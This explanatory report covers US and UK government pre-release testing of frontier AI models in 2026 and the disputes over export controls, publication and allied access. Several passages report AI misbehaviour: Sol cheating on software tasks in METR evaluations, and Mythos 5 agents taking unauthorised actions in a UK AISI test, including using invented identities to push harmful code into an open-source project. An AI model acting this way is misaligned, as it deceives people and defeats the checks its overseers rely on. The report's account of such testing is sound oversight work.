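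OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities before the preview and run its own tests with outside experts. In those tests, Sol, the strongest version, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making the process routine, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

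The US centre then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July. A White House official disputed the claim of clearance, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

The review dealt with cyber risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. The order's cyber benchmark is not designed to catch that kind of behaviour.

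### Voluntary on paper

What officials did and said that summer is hard to reconcile with the official position that companies decide their own releases. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). Spencer Fane concluded that the framework is "coercive in practice".

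That seems right for the largest developers, though it doesn't fully explain OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic received its letter. It also wanted a wide release within weeks, and cooperating was probably the quickest way to get one.

Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and still lost the model for 18 days. So even full cooperation does not assure a developer that the government will leave its product alone. Both companies asked for a predictable process, and Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government power to block unsafe releases under clear rules.

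The government's leverage also has limits. Export controls apply to foreigners' access, so a company that could verify its users' nationality might continue to serve Americans. The controls would also do little about an open-weights model that people had already downloaded, and they don't require a test. Anthropic promised the government expanded pre-release access to future models to help resolve the dispute, but a company with less to lose could refuse.

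### Who is in charge?

Responsibility is split between intelligence, economic and White House officials.

| Body | Role under the order | Part in the events of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Its director decides the threshold | Key role in the voluntary testing programme |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises on the threshold and framework | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6; withheld framework documents |
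| Office of Science and Technology Policy | The president's science adviser advises on the threshold | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| Department of Commerce | Advises through the director of NIST | BIS restricted Anthropic's models; the US centre tested models from both companies |
| Treasury and CISA | Design the framework with the NSA | No public part in either case |

The order does not name the US centre, although the centre did the testing in both cases. Officials reportedly wanted the traditional security agencies to lead on national security matters, according to the Center for AI Safety. In Anthropic's case, Kessler told the committee that BIS had not put the letter through the interagency review it uses for export licences, and that no such review was required. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the US centre.

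The centre's position has become less clear since then, because the White House has reportedly asked it to answer informally to a White House office. The Anthropic case makes critics' fear of political influence easy to understand, because the administration was already in conflict with the company. Lutnick addressed the letter lifting the controls to another Anthropic executive rather than to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the administration had targeted. If the same White House supervises the testers, developers will find it difficult to tell a technical finding from a political one.

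A related criticism is that the same agency may both set the standard and apply it. The NSA's director decides the threshold using a classified benchmark, and the agency also has a leading role in the testing, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats companies alike. The NSA also has an interest as a user of these systems. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times reported that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to conduct cyberattacks.

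Supporters of closer White House involvement reply that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because the centre's budget is small and the order gave it no guaranteed role. There is a similar argument for the NSA, since few other agencies know as much about offensive hacking. But neither argument is a reason for the people who set the threshold to also judge the models, or for having no independent body review their decisions.

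### Bills in Congress

Lawmakers from both parties have questioned the government's approach. On 18 June Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter to Lutnick that called the restriction a "significant new application" of export control powers. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases, but told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

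In July, the Congressional Research Service cited the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) as an example of relevant legislation. The bill would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. Its title suggests a focus on discrimination rather than cyberattacks or weapons. It was still a proposal in July and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

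The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is closer to the subject of the Bletchley statement. It covers security testing of frontier models and would require independent audits of their developers. It would also override local laws on AI development but preserve those on how people deploy AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It was still a draft in July.

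## Has the United States shared its results with other governments and the public?

The United States has worked closely with Britain on testing, but there is little public evidence that it has shared results on unreleased models with anyone else. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing its reviews. In September, the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had examined them. It reportedly dropped that request in October, and UK AISI tested an unreleased OpenAI model in November.

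At Bletchley, governments planned to share test results, where they could do so safely, with countries where a model would be deployed. They also planned to work towards common testing methods. They did not promise to publish anything, so sharing results only with those countries' governments is consistent with the statement.

### The memorandum with Britain

On 1 April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes. They agreed to share information about the capabilities and risks of models, develop a common approach to testing and explore staff exchanges. They also planned at least one joint test, on a model already available to the public.

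UK AISI gave the US centre its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, and that autumn the two jointly tested two unreleased models. In 2025 both looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. This collaboration is the clearest case of the United States doing what the sharing clause describes, but it involved only one ally, and the first known results went from the UK to the US.

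### The international network

The United States has cooperated with other countries mostly on testing methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All of them except Kenya had backed the Bletchley statement.

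In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent things when answering from a supplied text. They mainly wanted to find out why testers in different countries get different results from the same model. This work is useful for developing shared standards, but it gave no government an early look at a new model, because anyone had been able to download Llama 3.1 since July. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents.

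In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The United States was still a member then, but it is unclear how active the country has been since.

The US centre's current remit suggests that cooperation is no longer a priority. NIST lists six tasks for the centre, and none is sharing results with foreign governments. Instead, the centre is to help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. The governments at Bletchley had planned to develop standards together, although a dominant country can still produce standards that others adopt.

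### The halt to public reports

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the US centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The centre would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the executive order assigned a new group to work that the centre was already doing.

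A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil reported for Reuters that details of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI had also disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

The evidence that the centre stopped publishing its research is now stronger than the evidence about who ordered it to stop. The Associated Press reported the halt in November, in the story carried by ABC News. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the centre no longer released reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. They do not seem to have received a public answer, and the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre.

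One publication is inconsistent with a complete halt. NIST's website carries the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weights model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. The title uses the name CAISI, so the assessment probably came out before the centre was renamed in the autumn.

The pause may have applied only to models that American companies submit voluntarily, or officials may have made an exception for a Chinese competitor. An assessment of GLM-5.2 need not reveal an American company's secrets, and evaluating "adversary" systems is part of the centre's remit. Either way, the public can read the US government's assessment of a Chinese model released that summer but not of the American models released around the same time.

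Officials also had no plan to publish the details of the new review framework when they met AI companies on 4 August to discuss it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two share an underlying model, and only approved users get Mythos, which is less restricted, as with the version 5 pair. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the FT's claim that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from UK AISI before release. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

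UK AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic had announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. It did not explain why the restriction had to apply to a government tester. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also restricted the previous version, Mythos 5, to selected American organisations after a US government review, but UK AISI was able to test it.

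In August, as Ticong recounts, UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs during one of those earlier tests. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented identities to win over its maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations. That pause may partly explain why UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, but neither side has confirmed this.

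Britain also lost the chance to check before launch whether Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5. UK AISI was well placed to do this because it had just watched the older model misbehave on a real network. By Anthropic's own measure, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but the company warned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world.

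The European Union was further behind. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks and did not have Mythos 5.1.

### The request to let American testers go first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

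The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It fits with what the administration had been doing since the summer. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from the two developers.

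If the policy applied to every new model, it didn't always exclude Britain. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, supports this, as it includes UK AISI evaluations of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and of how easily people can monitor it. American testers may have finished with GPT-6 Astra early enough for UK AISI to test it before release.

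### Britain gets its access back

The White House reversed its request in October, according to the Telegraph. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) but received no immediate reply from the president's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds, citing the Telegraph, that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. Access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind was also restored, which, if correct, means the American restriction had applied to a laboratory headquartered in London.

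The next major release provided better evidence. The British institute tested OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI released the model four days later, on 17 November. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the Guardian the British had tested a pre-deployment version.

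On 1 December, UK AISI published its results from Zero Energy, a test that simulates a company's computer network. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers planted no route for an attacker, so a model had to find one. With cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra's attempts were part of the testing before its September release or came later.

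So British access has resumed in practice, at least for OpenAI's models. It is not publicly known whether UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1 or any other unreleased model from Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

The evidence for the year's main events is uneven:

| Event in 2026 | Original report | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June: officials halt the US centre's public reports | Wall Street Journal, unnamed sources | The AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing; the White House has not confirmed who gave the order |
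| September: UK AISI does not get Mythos 5.1 before launch | Financial Times | The institute's head acknowledged it; the reason is unconfirmed |
| September: White House asks for US tests first | Politico, including an unnamed US official | An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| October: White House drops the request | The Telegraph | UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November |

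### Who should see a model first?

The security argument for testing in the United States first is reasonable. A model that can find unknown software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it, so a government has good reason to repair its own systems before more people get access. Outside testing also carries risks, as the August incident showed. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

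These are better reasons for a short delay than for excluding a close ally. But if the American review lasts until launch day, Britain loses the period in which a developer can most easily change its safeguards. The US centre could well have a long queue, since its budget is much smaller than UK AISI's. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, noted that the British institute has more overall capacity than the US centre and called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent".

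Other countries also bear some of the risk. The Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the dangers "do not stop at national borders". Someone can use a model to attack a country that has never examined it. Fable 5.1, built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, was on general release, which weakens any argument from Anthropic that the sharing clause did not apply because it had not deployed Mythos 5.1 in Britain. The clause also concerns test results rather than access to models, so the United States could have met it by sending the British government its own findings. Whether it did so is not public.

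Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, instead concluded from the episode that an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would be harder to enforce against a company whose own government had told it to wait.

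The case for keeping results from the public is weaker, provided the developer has had time to fix what the testers found. Detailed findings can help attackers, and companies might share less if they expected it to be published, but a government can leave out the dangerous details. UK AISI published success rates and costs for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model's release.

SecureBio (2026), a private biosecurity group, reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that an early version of the model, with its external filters off, rarely refused requests about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio then published a summary after the launch. In its two published tests in 2024, the US centre also told the developer first and published after the launch.
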